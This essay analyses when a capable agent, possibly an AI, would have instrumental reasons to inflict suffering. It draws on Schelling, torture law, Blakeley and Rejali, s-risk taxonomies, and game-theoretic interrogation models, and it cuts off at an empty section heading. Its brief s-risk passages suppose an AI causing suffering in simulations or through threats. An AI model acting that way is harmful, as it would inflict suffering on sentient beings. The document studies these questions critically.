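# When would a capable agent have instrumental reasons to inflict suffering?

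## What counts as an instrumental reason, and how to test for one

An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it brings about something else you want. For example, most train commuters ride because they want to get to work. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, an army, a government, or perhaps a piece of software. Agents can also have instrumental reasons to inflict suffering. Police forces have beaten suspects to get confessions that would close a case, and governments have tortured dissidents to deter other dissidents.

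For decades, political scientists and historians have studied the use of suffering as a means to an end. More recently, researchers who worry about the long-run effects of artificial intelligence have asked whether a very capable AI system might find it useful to cause suffering even if it hated no one. A more capable agent can hurt people more effectively, but it also has more ways of getting what it wants without hurting them, and it has little reason to hurt them when another method works better.

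### By-product, end or means

By-product suffering is suffering that an agent causes but does not need. Factory farms cause a great deal of it. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) attributes the misery of farmed animals to economics, since the cheapest way to meet demand for animal products happens to involve wretched conditions. An egg farm does not need its hens to suffer, because it would sell the same eggs at the same price if they felt nothing.

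A sadist does need it. A victim who felt nothing would spoil the whole exercise, because the sadist has a terminal preference for suffering, that is, a preference for something for its own sake. So does a person who wants wrongdoers to suffer because they deserve it, beyond anything that would deter the next offender. (Spite, the wish to frustrate what others want, belongs in the same family.)

Suppose a secret police force tortures a union organiser so that other workers stop coming to meetings. The organiser's pain is a means to that end, and nobody in the force has to enjoy inflicting it.

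The main test is whether the agent would lose anything if the victim felt nothing. The farm would lose nothing, but the sadist and the ministry both would. Those two differ in what they would do if the halls emptied for some other reason: the ministry could stop inflicting suffering, while the sadist would continue.

The economist Thomas Schelling raised a version of this question in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He distinguished taking or destroying something by brute force from using the power to hurt. Brute force works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, but hurting requires a victim who can feel pain or has something to lose. On its own, hurting "gains nothing and saves nothing directly", so unless the motive is sport or revenge, its only purpose is to change what somebody does. In his example, the wars against the Comanches,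 exterminating them was brute force, while raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion. The pain might have looked much the same in both cases, so the injury alone does not reveal the motive. Schelling added that motives in war are often mixed and confused, so a single act can fit more than one description.

The deciding question should also specify that everyone who matters to the plan knows the victim feels nothing. The other workers are frightened because they believe the organiser suffered. Real pain is one way to produce that belief, but a regime that could stage a convincing fake would lose nothing if the organiser felt nothing.

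Philosophers draw a similar distinction to decide which acts are permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes the principle that one may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect that one may not cause as a means. In the standard example, a terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while a tactical bomber hits a military target knowing that the same number of civilians will die. The example is also useful for studying incentives because it shows what would make the killing stop. With a precise enough bomb, the tactical bomber could destroy the target and spare the civilians, but the terror bomber would have no reason to use it because his plan depends on their deaths.

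The doctrine's critics have found a difficulty that also applies here, which philosophers call the problem of closeness. Some harms are so closely tied to the means that nobody can say with confidence whether the agent intends them. We can settle some of these cases by imagining the same situation without the suffering. During the American siege of Vera Cruz in 1847, as Schelling recounts, foreign consuls asked General Scott to let women, children and neutrals leave, and Scott refused because he was counting on pressure from inside the city. Civilians who felt no fear or grief would have exerted no pressure, so their distress was a means. Hunger in a siege is harder to classify because it weakens the defenders and makes them miserable at once, and it is hard to remove the misery without imagining a different kind of creature. Observers are also biased. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy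 reports experiments by Joshua Knobe in which people more readily called a result intentional when they disapproved of it, so we should trust an enemy's account of why a regime hurts people somewhat less.

Using a person is also different from using that person's suffering. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* gives slavery as an example of suffering that was generally not intentional, except for corporal punishment. Slaveholders profited from enslaved people's labour, and exhaustion was a by-product of that labour, whereas whipping was meant to cause pain.

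### What the law calls torture

The best-known legal definition of torture is in Article 1 of the *Convention against Torture*, which the United Nations adopted in 1984. It defines torture as severe physical or mental pain or suffering that someone inflicts intentionally and for a purpose, where a public official carries out, instigates, consents to or acquiesces in the act. The purposes it names are obtaining information or a confession, punishment, intimidation or coercion, and "any reason based on discrimination of any kind". The definition also covers torturing one person to get information from another or to frighten another. It excludes pain arising only from lawful sanctions.

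Most of that list is instrumental. Information and intimidation plainly are, and so is a confession, which differs from information because a prosecutor can use it whether or not it is true. *How Not to Talk About Torture*, by the political scientist Darius Rejali (1991), connects torture for confessions with courts that demand very strict proof, where a confession is often the only sure way to a conviction. Punishment is instrumental when it is meant to deter, but not when the offender's suffering is itself the goal. Discrimination is more a ground for choosing victims than a goal, and it can cover plain hatred as easily as a policy of keeping a minority down.

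A 2020 report by the UN Special Rapporteur on torture (in the Atlas of Torture database) goes further, describing all torture as the use of severe pain as a means to some purpose. That is a fair reading of "purpose" in the legal sense, but the purpose need not lie beyond the pain itself. For a retributive torturer, the victim's pain is the purpose. The Convention's wording does exclude the factory-farm pattern, since neglect and indifference are not intentional infliction.

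### Why look at regimes

States are the best-studied capable agents that hurt people on purpose. Rejali argues that only they have the resources to torture systematically, because a torture complex needs detention centres, trained staff, doctors, typists and public relations officers. Organisations of that size also leave records. When Vietnamese forces drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia, they retreated so quickly that the prison at Tuol Sleng survived with its records, including biographies of the torturers and a manual for interrogators. The manual says that torture is a means of getting answers and "not something we do for fun", but also that the interrogators have been relying on it too much. The staff were already treating the suffering as something other than a means.

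That complaint points to the first weakness in any comparison between regimes and AI systems. A regime is made up of thousands of people with tempers, careers and grudges, so "the regime wants" is shorthand. Rejali describes guards drifting into blackmail, smuggling and sadism. An AI system might have no such staff, or might have failings that no police force has ever had. The victims differ too. Nearly everything known about coercion concerns human bodies and human fear, and it is unsettled whether an AI system can suffer.

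The historical record is also skewed. States that torture do so in secret, and officials who say that torture succeeded do not mention the false confessions. Threats that succeed leave few traces. Schelling observes that Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, yet violence still made the Danes submit. A count of victims therefore misses part of what the power to hurt achieves. For all these reasons, applying the history of regimes to AI requires inference. That history can suggest which conditions make suffering useful to an agent, but not how often AI systems would meet them.

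### Three functions of torture, and a route with no function

The political scientist Ruth Blakeley gives the most useful account of those conditions in *Why torture?* (2007). She argues that states torture for security, stability and legitimacy, usually on behalf of their elites.

Governments justify torture on security grounds, claiming that pain will make a prisoner reveal what they know about a threat. This is the information motive, which means inflicting or threatening suffering to get information. Blakeley grants that this may sometimes work but finds no evidence that it works widely.

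A state that uses torture to maintain stability relies on fear. It tortures an opponent, lets the news spread, and expects the rest of the population to keep quiet. This is the deterrence motive, which is to inflict or threaten suffering so that the victim or onlookers comply or stay passive. Publicity is part of how this works. In Guatemala, the authorities allowed newspapers to print photographs of dead torture victims, ostensibly to help families find missing relatives. Blakeley holds that most torture serves this function and that relatively little serves to gather intelligence. She supports the claim with case histories, many from Cold War Latin America, rather than a count, so the ranking is more secure than any estimate of the proportions.

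Legitimacy is harder to classify. Blakeley mainly discusses liberal states whose officials claim a right to torture in exceptional circumstances. In making this claim, officials present themselves as trustworthy defenders and the prisoners as evil, and those identities in turn support the claim. Whether anyone learns anything from the prisoner is, she writes, "entirely irrelevant" to this process. The closest match is the signalling motive, which is to inflict suffering, or show readiness to, so that others revise their beliefs about the agent's strength or resolve. Both depend on influencing an audience, but an official who says "we may do this because we are the good side" is not advertising strength, and much of the political benefit comes from winning the argument over the right before anyone uses it. Evidence for one motive is therefore not automatically evidence for the other. The benefit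 may also be limited to the domestic audience. Blakeley cites 2005 polling in which almost two-thirds of Americans supported secret interrogation of terror suspects, while similar majorities in several allied countries opposed allowing it.

Blakeley finds that torture serves functions, though she stresses that its results often differ from what the torturers intended. Rejali is more suspicious of looking for functions. He argues that torture complexes are expensive, undisciplined and no better than ordinary police work at producing reliable information. Argentina and Iran went on torturing intensely after they had crushed their opposition. Explaining why businessmen or generals support such a system does not by itself explain what happens inside it.

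His doubts allow for a fourth route, institutional drift, in which abuse spreads or persists through delegation, weak oversight and habit, without anyone deciding that it serves the institution's goal. Leaders need no motive for it. A minister may gain nothing from a practice that a hundred subordinates continue because it is their job, and some of them may have instrumental reasons of their own, such as earning a salary. When we ask what the institution would lose if its victims felt nothing, the answer may therefore be "nothing", even though the suffering is deliberate.

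### Where s-risks fit

Writers on AI and suffering mostly write in terms of s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a far larger scale than any so far. Baumann counts only suffering several orders of magnitude above the present level, which excludes even factory farming. The field is openly speculative, and Baumann calls his scenarios informed guesses. DiGiovanni lists reasons to think such outcomes are very improbable: there is no direct evidence for them, and most intelligent agents have incentives to shape the future toward other goals. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers astronomical suffering alongside human extinction and calls both risks "purported".

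Baumann sorts s-risks by how they arise. Incidental s-risks are side effects, as when an economy relies on cheap labour from minds that can suffer. Agential s-risks come from an agent that intends harm. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent, and the standard example is wild animals living with hunger and disease on many planets.

Suffering as a means falls into more than one class of risk. Baumann puts threats made in an escalating conflict under agential risks, but suffering that is "instrumental for information gain" under incidental ones. His example of the latter is an AI system that runs many simulations of minds to predict how people or other agents will behave. DiGiovanni's agential class explicitly includes an AI with suffering as an instrumental goal, and AIs that, as a tactic, destroy what the other side values.

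DiGiovanni suggests that someone running a detailed simulation might leave the suffering in because removing it could make the simulation less accurate or simply take effort. Suffering kept for accuracy is a means, because the agent would lose something if it were removed. Suffering left in to save effort is a by-product, as it is with the hens. Neither case involves the information motive, since nobody is pressing a simulated mind to give up a secret. Natural suffering is not instrumental, because no agent has a reason for it.

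### When suffering pays

An agent may have some instrumental reason to hurt and a much better reason to do something else. Whether suffering pays depends on a comparison:

p_s·V − c_s > p_a·V − c_a

V is the value of the aim to the agent, p the chance of achieving it and c the cost. The subscript s stands for using suffering and a for the best alternative, which may be doing nothing. Using suffering is better for the agent only if the left side is larger. The victim's pain adds to c only if the agent cares about the victim, so a larger left side means that the agent has an incentive to inflict suffering, not that doing so is justified.

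The condition can be rearranged as (p_s − p_a)·V > c_s − c_a, which shows that V only multiplies the difference between the two chances of success. If inflicting suffering is no more likely to succeed than the alternative, raising V does not strengthen the case for it. This is often overlooked in the "ticking bomb" argument, which concerns whether one may torture a terrorist to save a thousand civilians. V is enormous in that case, but the argument's force comes from an assumption, usually unstated, that p_a is close to zero.

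Five questions fill in the terms.

1. *Is there a victim who can suffer?* A threat of pure damage, as Schelling remarks, does not work on an unmanned vehicle. Without a victim, suffering adds nothing to p_s.
2. *Through which motive does the suffering help?* It has to be information, deterrence or signalling, by some mechanism that one can state. If no mechanism turns up, the suffering is probably a by-product, a terminal preference or drift.
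3. *What is the best alternative?* This fixes p_a and c_a. Comparing torture with inaction, when patient questioning or a bribe was available, flatters torture.
4. *Will the target believe that compliance ends it?* Schelling insists that a threat needs a matching assurance. A person who expects the same pain whatever he does has no reason to give way. Here the agent runs into a commitment problem, the difficulty of making a threat or promise believable when one will later gain by breaking it. A sadist is badly placed to coerce anybody, because nobody believes that he will stop. With onlookers, the matter is whether they think staying passive keeps them safe.
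5. *What does it cost the agent?* Staff and prisons are the small part. General Jacques Massu, a French commander in the Algerian war, conceded years later that torture had turned most Algerians against France, Blakeley reports. Losses of that kind belong in c_s even when they arrive late.

Suppose finding a hidden arms store is worth 100 to a garrison (all numbers here are invented). Torturing a prisoner has a 30 per cent chance of success and brings a loss of 25, mainly in local cooperation. Ordinary questioning and paid informants have a 40 per cent chance and bring a loss of 10.

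| Case | V | p_s | c_s | p_a | c_a | Suffering yields | Alternative yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.3 | 25 | 0.4 | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| Only alternative is to do nothing | 100 | 0.3 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Stakes ten times higher | 1,000 | 0.3 | 25 | 0.4 | 10 | 275 | 390 |
| Suffering works better, stakes doubled | 200 | 0.5 | 25 | 0.4 | 10 | 75 | 70 |

At the starting point, torture yields a small gain, so a garrison could honestly report that it "worked", but using informants would serve the garrison's own goals better. If no informants are available, torture becomes the right choice by that standard. Raising the stakes tenfold increases the informants' advantage from 25 to 115. High stakes can make torture the better choice only if it is more likely to succeed than using informants, and with the figures in the last row this happens once V passes 150.

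The garrison acts on its own estimate of the chances. If its officers think torture succeeds 60 per cent of the time when the true figure is 30 per cent, then at the original stakes they expect 35 from torture and 30 from the informants. They will therefore choose torture, which will yield 5 on average.

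## Testing for an information motive: when could coercion extract what someone knows?

A garrison that tortures a prisoner to find an arms store does not know how likely torture is to reveal the location. It could estimate this from past cases or with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what other people decide. A game theorist specifies what the interrogator and the prisoner each want, then works out what each would do if both were thinking clearly. This approach leaves out panic, faulty memory and cruelty for its own sake, which mostly makes torture look more effective than it is. The assumption that the prisoner calculates may have the opposite effect.

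The most useful model of this kind is in *Torture and the Commitment Problem*, by the economists Baliga and Ely (2016). It covers only torture for information, not torture meant to terrorize or to force confessions.

### The interrogator and the suspect

An interrogator (the principal, in the economists' terms) holds a suspect (the agent) who may or may not know about a coming attack. Four numbers describe the situation:

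- μ0 is the probability, in the interrogator's eyes, that the suspect knows anything.
- x is how much an informed suspect knows, measured by what it is worth to her.
- Δ is what one period of pain costs the suspect.
- c is what inflicting that period of pain costs the interrogator.

In each period the interrogator can demand some information and threaten pain if she does not get it. The suspect either hands it over or endures the pain for that period. She can check what he tells her, for example by sending someone to a house he names, so a false address counts as silence. A suspect who knows nothing cannot meet her demand. For each unit of information given up, the suspect loses as much as the interrogator gains.

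The interrogator takes no pleasure in inflicting suffering, so c is above zero. It may stand for her revulsion, the risk of prosecution, or time she could spend on someone else. Interrogators' time was short at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, for example. Baliga and Ely cite an army report in which General George Fay described the few interrogators there leaving their work to screen large numbers of detainees with little or no intelligence value.

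### A threat the interrogator could not take back

Suppose first that she can bind herself to any plan she likes. She demands y units and announces that silence will bring τ periods of pain. An informed suspect gives in if the information costs him no more than the pain would, that is, if y ≤ Δτ. The shortest threat that works is therefore τ = y/Δ. If he is informed, he talks and she gains y. If he is ignorant, he cannot talk, and she has to carry out the threat at a cost of cτ. On average she gets

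μ0·y − (1 − μ0)·c·y/Δ = y·[μ0 − (1 − μ0)·c/Δ]

The bracket does not contain y, so her best demand is either everything or nothing. Coercion pays only if μ0Δ ≥ (1 − μ0)c.

In an invented example, the suspect has an even chance of being informed (μ0 = 0.5), Δ = 1, c = 0.5, and there are 100 units of information. The condition holds because 0.5 is more than 0.25. The interrogator threatens 100 periods of pain. She gains 100 if the suspect is informed and loses 50 if not, for an average gain of 25. She needs enough time to carry out the threat, so with a deadline T periods away, she can extract at most TΔ.

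Under this plan, informed suspects talk at once, so all the suffering falls on people who know nothing. The proportion of detainees who know nothing therefore matters a great deal. Schiemann (2017), in *Tortured Logic*, cites Rejali's finding that during the Battle of Algiers the French arrested, on the most charitable count, 15 innocent people for every insurgent. If every insurgent had known something useful, μ0 would have been one in sixteen, and coercion would have been worthwhile for the interrogator only if each period of pain was at least 15 times as bad for the suspect as inflicting it was for the interrogator.

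### Why an informed suspect keeps quiet

Coercive interrogation depends on a threat to keep hurting a suspect who stays silent and a promise to stop if the suspect talks. An interrogator who can change her mind has reasons to break both. Baliga and Ely call this the commitment problem.

If the threat of further pain made informed suspects talk at once, a suspect still silent after the first period would have to be ignorant. The interrogator would lose c and gain nothing by hurting him further, so she would stop. An informed suspect can foresee this, so he endures one period, passes for ignorant and keeps his secret. Marginal Revolution's *Jeff Ely on torture and commitment* (2010) gives Ely's short version of the argument: if torture brought quick concessions, it would end quickly for anyone who held out, "But then there would be no concession."

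The promise to stop once a suspect talks is no more believable. A suspect who gives up one address has proved that he knows things and is now the interrogator's best source. The interrogator will want the next address, and lives may depend on it. Economists call this a ratchet effect, after firms that reveal how cheaply they can produce and then face tougher targets from their regulator. Baliga and Ely quote an Al Qaeda manual warning members that giving up a little information brings more torture.

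In the worst case for the interrogator, these expectations make torture useless. The suspect refuses every demand because he expects that any concession would lead to him giving up everything he knows. She expects him to refuse, so she does not torture him. Baliga and Ely prove that this outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing course alone, whenever the periods are short enough that Δ < δx. Here δ, a number below one, is the weight both sides give the next period relative to this one. In the example, a period of pain is a loss of 1 (Δ) and the secrets are worth 100 (x), so the condition holds unless the suspect hardly cares about the future.

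If only ignorant suspects gave false answers, an interrogator could check every answer and still learn the truth from the informed ones. But if she cannot make binding commitments, informed suspects also have a reason to lie.

### How long the threat can last

Other equilibria are better for the interrogator, and Baliga and Ely calculate a limit on how good they can be. Silence has to leave her suspicious enough to continue, so informed suspects must confess slowly. If the suspect is informed with probability μ, and an informed suspect confesses in this period with probability q, then after a silent period the probability that he is informed falls to

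μ(1 − q)/(1 − μq)

The problem is easiest to solve backwards from the final period of torture. In that period, the suspect will give up information worth at most Δ, because that is all the pain he has left to avoid. The interrogator gains Δ if he is informed and loses c if he is not, so she goes ahead only if the probability that he is informed is at least c/(Δ + c). With the figures above, that threshold is one third.

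In the period before, a threat to continue is believable only if a suspect who stays silent still has a one-third chance of being informed. If that chance starts at one half, an informed suspect can confess with a probability of at most one half. The interrogator therefore has a one-in-four chance of a confession worth up to 2 units and a three-in-four chance of losing 0.5, for an average gain of at most 0.125. A single period would have given her 0.25, so planning a longer interrogation makes her worse off in this case.

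The same reasoning applies to longer interrogations. With j periods left, a confession brings at most jΔ, so inflicting pain is worthwhile only if the chance of a confession in that period is at least c/(jΔ + c). Each silent period therefore uses up some of her suspicion, and she had only μ0 to begin with. It follows that coercion lasts at most K periods, where K is the largest k for which

Σ (1 − μ0)·c/(jΔ + c) ≤ μ0, summing over j = 1, …, k

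In the example, the first six terms are 0.167, 0.100, 0.071, 0.056, 0.045 and 0.038, which add up to 0.478. Adding the seventh term brings the total to 0.511, above the limit of 0.5, so K is 6. An informed suspect faces at most six periods of pain and will give up at most 6 of his 100 units.

The condition does not depend on x, the amount the suspect knows. If he knew ten times as much, he would be worth 250 to an interrogator who could commit herself in advance, but an interrogator who could not would still stop after six periods.

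| Case | Δ | c | Value with full commitment | K | Ceiling without it (KΔ) | Tighter ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.5 | 25 | 6 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Cost to the interrogator halved | 1 | 0.25 | 37.5 | 42 | 42 | 0.76 |
| Decision reconsidered ten times as often | 0.1 | 0.05 | 25 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.025 |

The interrogator may get much less than either upper bound. Baliga and Ely call KΔ crude because it counts what an informed suspect could give up but ignores the interrogator's costs and the chance that the suspect knows nothing. When c is halved, KΔ exceeds the value with full commitment, so it is uninformative there. The last column comes from a second bound in the same theorem, which accounts for costs. By that measure, losing the ability to commit reduces the interrogator's value at the starting point by about 99 per cent.

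The last row matters most in practice. Dividing time into periods partly commits the interrogator, because she cannot change her mind during one. If she reconsiders ten times as often, each period inflicts a tenth of the pain and costs a tenth as much. K is still 6, but the six periods now take a tenth of the time. The value of torture approaches zero as the periods get shorter and shorter. Baliga and Ely think real interrogations come close to this, and cite an interrogator's memoir from Iraq that describes frequent decisions about whether to continue with a suspect or move to another.

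### The ticking bomb as an assumption

The ticking-bomb argument assumes that an attack will come at a known time and that there is no alternative to torture. Hans Draminsky Petersen, a doctor who has served on the UN's Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, listed its other assumptions in a comment on Schiemann's article. The authorities must know that an attack is coming, that the captive is one of the perpetrators, and that he has the one piece of information that would prevent it. They must also know that they will recognise the truth when they hear it and that the torture will then stop.

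In the story, the suspect is known to be informed (μ0 = 1), the answer is easy to verify and the interrogator keeps her promise. The first condition is especially powerful. Baliga and Ely show that if everyone knows the suspect is informed and k periods remain before the deadline, he will give up as much as kΔ, and the interrogator will never have to carry out the threat.

If she is only half sure, she can extract much less. A suspect who talks early faces demands in every remaining period, so he will talk only if staying silent would be just as bad for him. Once torture starts to produce confessions, it must therefore continue without a break until the deadline, but she will not keep torturing someone for long as he seems less and less likely to know anything. She therefore waits, and with the example's figures she does best to hold off until the final period and demand a single unit, for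 an expected payoff of 0.25. The deadline helps her by guaranteeing that the torture will end, which takes the place of a promise. Even so, she could do at least as well in the best equilibrium without a deadline, and better if she values early information more than late.

The model also assumes that information is useful in pieces. This fails for a bomb's disarming code, because even most of a code is worth nothing. Near the end, the interrogator would have to demand the rest of the code all at once, and the suspect would refuse if keeping it was worth more to him than avoiding one more period of pain. Knowing this, she would not torture him in the last period. The same reasoning then rules out torture in the period before, and so on back to the start, so torture is worth nothing to her. The argument does not depend on μ0, so being certain that he knows the code would not help her.

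The ticking-bomb scenario also leaves out how the emergency arose. Mialon, Mialon and Stinchcombe (2010), in *Torture in Counterterrorism*, point out that a bomb is ticking only because earlier efforts to prevent the attack have failed. They model an agency that is allowed to torture when its evidence against a suspect is strong. The agency might work harder beforehand to gather that evidence, or it might work less because it has torture to fall back on. If the second effect is larger, attacks become more likely and the evidence against suspects gets worse. Allowing torture could therefore help create a situation in which a government has no alternative to it.

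### Money, harsher methods and hired specialists

Of the ways Baliga and Ely consider for the interrogator to escape her commitment problem, paying the suspect works best, provided that torture is truly unavailable. Offering money to an ignorant suspect costs her nothing, because he has nothing to sell. An informed suspect can talk without exposing himself to further demands for nothing in return, because the interrogator has to pay again for each further piece of information. She can pay in small instalments and still get everything worth buying, however often she reconsiders.

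A trade must offer some gain, so suppose the suspect's 100 units are worth 200 to the interrogator. When he is informed, she pays him 100 and keeps the other 100, so her average gain across informed and uninformed suspects is 50. If she could bind herself to a threat, coercion would be better, giving her 75 because she would not have to pay. If she cannot, coercion gives her at most about 1.5, so paying is better.

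The ban on torture is necessary because without it, the suspect would refuse even the first payment. Accepting it would show that he knows something, and the interrogator would then rather threaten him with torture than pay again, since she would expect him to give in before she had to carry out the threat. Payment also has drawbacks outside the model. It may encourage crime, and many people would find it repugnant to pay a terrorist. Payment fails altogether with a suspect who values his secret more than the interrogator does.

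Questioning can also work when the interrogator cannot commit to a plan in advance. *Designing Interrogations* (Ispano and Vida, 2023) models an officer who has some evidence and a suspect who has only a rough idea of how strong it is. The suspect gives his account first. If the evidence is strong compared with his story, the officer shows it to him and lets him answer again. A guilty suspect then retracts his lie and she forgives it, while an innocent one keeps to his account. This exchange works as well for her as the best plan she could have committed to. However, the officer only has to learn whether the suspect is guilty, which is simpler than making him reveal a network of hiding places. She also needs evidence that can expose a lie, and she can threaten prosecution.

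Under a deadline, having harsher methods available can leave the interrogator worse off, even if she never meant to use them. Suppose two periods remain and the suspect loses 1 per period under the milder method. He loses 2 in total whether he talks now or stays silent, so he is willing to talk. Suppose she also has a harsher method, under which he loses 3 per period and which is disproportionately burdensome for her to use. She would not use it on a suspect who might be ignorant, but once he has talked she will threaten him with it. He now loses 4 by talking and still only 2 by staying silent, so he says nothing. In *Torture*, an earlier version of the work, Ely and Baliga (2010) reported that greater intensity leaves the interrogator worse off if the torture goes on long enough.

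She could also give the job to someone who enjoys it. A mild sadist will keep hurting a silent suspect even when he is sure that the suspect knows nothing, so his threat to continue is believable. An informed suspect might then reveal everything, but slowly, because each remaining secret can prevent another period of pain. However, the sadist will also hurt people when he is not collecting information. In the example, the employer gains 25 from the first 100 periods and then loses 0.5 in each later one, so the gain is gone by period 150. A stronger sadist would not bother to ask questions. The employer could dismiss the sadist at the right moment, but an employer who can do that will do it as soon as a suspect seems to know nothing. Suspects will expect this, so the threat to continue will no longer be believable.

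Outside enforcement is hard to arrange for similar reasons. If nobody sees what an interrogator does, a court cannot fine her for breaking her word, and she cannot build a reputation for keeping it. Baliga and Ely argue that openness would not solve the problem either, because the public would want her to press a suspect who had talked and release one who seemed innocent.

*Judicial Torture as a Screening Device* (Chen and Tsai, 2015) simply assumes commitment. It models the courts of pre-modern Europe and China, where legal codes openly provided for torture. A suspect who denies a crime is investigated, and the magistrate tortures him only if the investigation turns up incriminating evidence. Investigations incriminate the guilty more often, so denial is riskier for them and more of them confess at the outset. Only the investigation separates the guilty from the innocent, since the model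 assumes that both are equally likely to break under torture. Better investigation at first makes torture more attractive to the magistrate, but beyond a certain point the evidence is good enough to convict without it. Chen and Tsai think this helps explain why European courts gave up torture. Even if its assumptions hold, the model explains how a court might decide whom to convict, which is different from learning a secret.

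### Eight ways an interrogation can end

The political scientist John Schiemann reached similarly pessimistic conclusions using game theory. In *Interrogational Torture* (2012), he chose this approach because he thought the available data could not settle whether torture works. His 2017 article explains the model in plain language. Defenders of torture promise reliable information from torture that is rare, no harsher than necessary and never used on the innocent. Schiemann asks whether their own assumptions would produce that result.

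Schiemann's detainees come in three types. Cooperative ones will talk if they believe talking ends the pain, resistant ones never give up anything true, and innocent ones know nothing. The detainee in turn cannot tell whether the interrogator is pragmatic or sadistic. *The "Game" of Torture* (Wantchekon and Healy, 1999) had also used this uncertainty. Schiemann assumes the interrogator is in fact pragmatic and would rather not torture. She may ask open questions ("where is the safe house?") or leading ones ("it's at 10 Maple Lane, isn't it?"). Different combinations of beliefs and questions lead to eight outcomes.

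| Outcome | What the interrogator gets | Whom she hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Complete information, selective torture | Everything a cooperative detainee knows | Innocent and resistant detainees |
| Complete information, surprise torture | Everything a cooperative detainee knows | All three types, including the one who has told her everything |
| Incomplete information, selective torture | Part of it, which she takes for the whole | Innocent and resistant detainees |
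| Incomplete information, surprise torture | Part of it | All three types |
| Ambiguous information | A "yes" that may or may not be true | Anyone who will not say yes |
| False confirmation | A "yes" that she knows to be worthless | Anyone who will not say yes |
| No information, torture | Nothing | All three types |
| No information, no torture | Nothing | Nobody |

The interrogator hurts somebody in seven of the eight cases but gets full information in only two. In both of those, she has to be willing to hurt innocent people, because if she spared everyone who said nothing, a cooperative detainee would say nothing too.

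Schiemann's model does not support his conclusion that torture is less reliable than a coin toss. Two of the eight outcomes do not amount to a probability of one in four, because the outcomes need not be equally likely. He also represents the relevant beliefs as a cube and measures how much of it each outcome fills. Getting complete information without torturing a detainee who has already told everything fills less than a quarter of the cube, but that share shows how often this would happen only if every combination of beliefs is equally common. His logical results are stronger. Leading questions cannot produce new information, and a threat that spares the innocent does not work.

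The two models give the same result for innocent suspects, but from different assumptions. Baliga and Ely assume that the interrogator can always recognise a true answer, whereas Schiemann's interrogator may mistake it for a lie and never knows whether she has heard everything. Baliga and Ely's suspect also knows that his interrogator dislikes torture, while Schiemann's has to guess whether his does. On these points Schiemann's model is more realistic and less favourable to torture. Baliga and Ely follow the interrogation over time, so they can show why a suspect would expect more demands after his first answer. In Schiemann's model, a detainee can tell everything and go unhurt if both sides happen to hold the right beliefs, but in Baliga and Ely's, an interrogator who cannot commit will not get a large secret out of a suspect who might be ignorant.

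Both models also assume that silence makes the interrogator less sure that her suspect knows anything. Glenn Carle, a former CIA officer, interrogated a detainee in the agency's programme after September 2001. In his comment on Schiemann's article, he writes that his superiors instead treated detention as proof that a man had information, and a missing answer as proof that he was hiding it. An organisation that thinks this way could keep up its threats for far more than K periods, so an informed suspect could not wait for it to lose interest. But it would have no way to notice when a suspect knew nothing, and would keep using resources to hurt him and gain nothing.

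### Whether people in pain bargain

All of this assumes that the suspect weighs consequences. Howes (2012), in *Torture Is Not a Game*, objects that torture attacks the capacity to choose, so treating it as a strategic contest misrepresents it and may tempt officials to try to perfect torture. Schiemann's reply, *Political Theory Is Not a Game* (2012), turns to victims' testimony. Henri Alleg, whom French paratroopers tortured in Algeria in 1957, recalled that one idea stayed clear in his mind: "Tell them nothing, don't help them in any way." He also remembered trying to work out which of their threats were bluffs.

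One man's memoir shows that some people can still reason under torture, but not that most can. Hunacek (2016), reviewing Schiemann's *Does Torture Work?*, remained doubtful that choices made under such pressure suit this kind of analysis. Petersen likewise thinks interrogators usually try to break the victim down until he no longer knows what he is saying.

If they are right, the consequences are mixed. A suspect who cannot plan cannot hold out strategically, so Baliga and Ely's limit would no longer protect his secret. But someone who does not know what he is saying is a poor source, and the interrogator would have to check everything he says. We would need historical evidence to tell whether broken prisoners reveal more truth than calculating ones. Hunacek quotes Schiemann as accepting that torture can work, but only under "conditions that hardly ever obtain in the real world", and only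 if the torturers are willing to torture innocent people.

### What an assessor should look for

Someone judging whether an agent really had an information motive, or would have one, can look for the conditions on which these results depend.

- The captives probably know something. Mass arrests, bounties and denunciations all lower μ0, and coercion cannot pay below c/(Δ + c) even with perfect commitment.
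- Interrogators ask open questions and check the answers. Leading questions suggest that they want a confession.
- Part of the information is useful without the rest.
- Something the interrogator cannot override makes her continue with the silent and stop with those who have talked, and the captives know about it. Secrecy makes this hard to believe, and so does the freedom to reconsider every hour.
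- Neither payment nor patient questioning would do as well, and this is not because the agent neglected them once it could use torture.
- The pain stops when the questions do. If it continues after the interrogators have lost interest in the answers, it serves some other motive or none.

A low cost to the interrogator is only weak evidence of an information motive. In the example, halving c raises the value of coercion from 25 to 37.5 for an agent that can bind itself, but only from 0.25 to at most 0.76 for one that cannot. High stakes are also weak evidence, because K does not depend on them.

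## Checking the information motive against the record

Governments that use torture rarely let outsiders see their files, which could embarrass officials or be used to prosecute them. Most of the records of American torture in Iraq and French torture in Algiers are still secret, according to a review on the website Everything Is Horrible. Human rights groups collect testimony instead, but they hear only from people who survived and were willing to talk. Ratings that compare countries' use of torture therefore have the same gaps.

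Because there is so little data, each side of the debate picks cases that support it. Critics can cite Marcus McDilda, an American pilot whom the Japanese secret police tortured after the bombing of Hiroshima. He knew nothing about atomic weapons, so he made up a story that the United States had a hundred of them and would bomb Tokyo and Kyoto next. Defenders can cite stories of plots that interrogators uncovered in time. These cases don't show how many other prisoners said nothing or lied.

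Nobody can ethically torture volunteers, so experiments cannot fill the gap. Psychologists have come closest by studying people under severe stress. Charles Morgan tested techniques from a US military course that prepares personnel for capture, and found that the techniques made volunteers less reliable at identifying people they had seen. Such studies suggest that harsh treatment damages memory, but they do not measure whether someone gives up a secret. The legal scholar Bloche has argued that science cannot prove that torture fails. *Torturing Without a Parachute*, a reply in the Texas Law Review, objects that many kinds of imperfect evidence can still undermine the case for torture.

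### The Toledo manuscript

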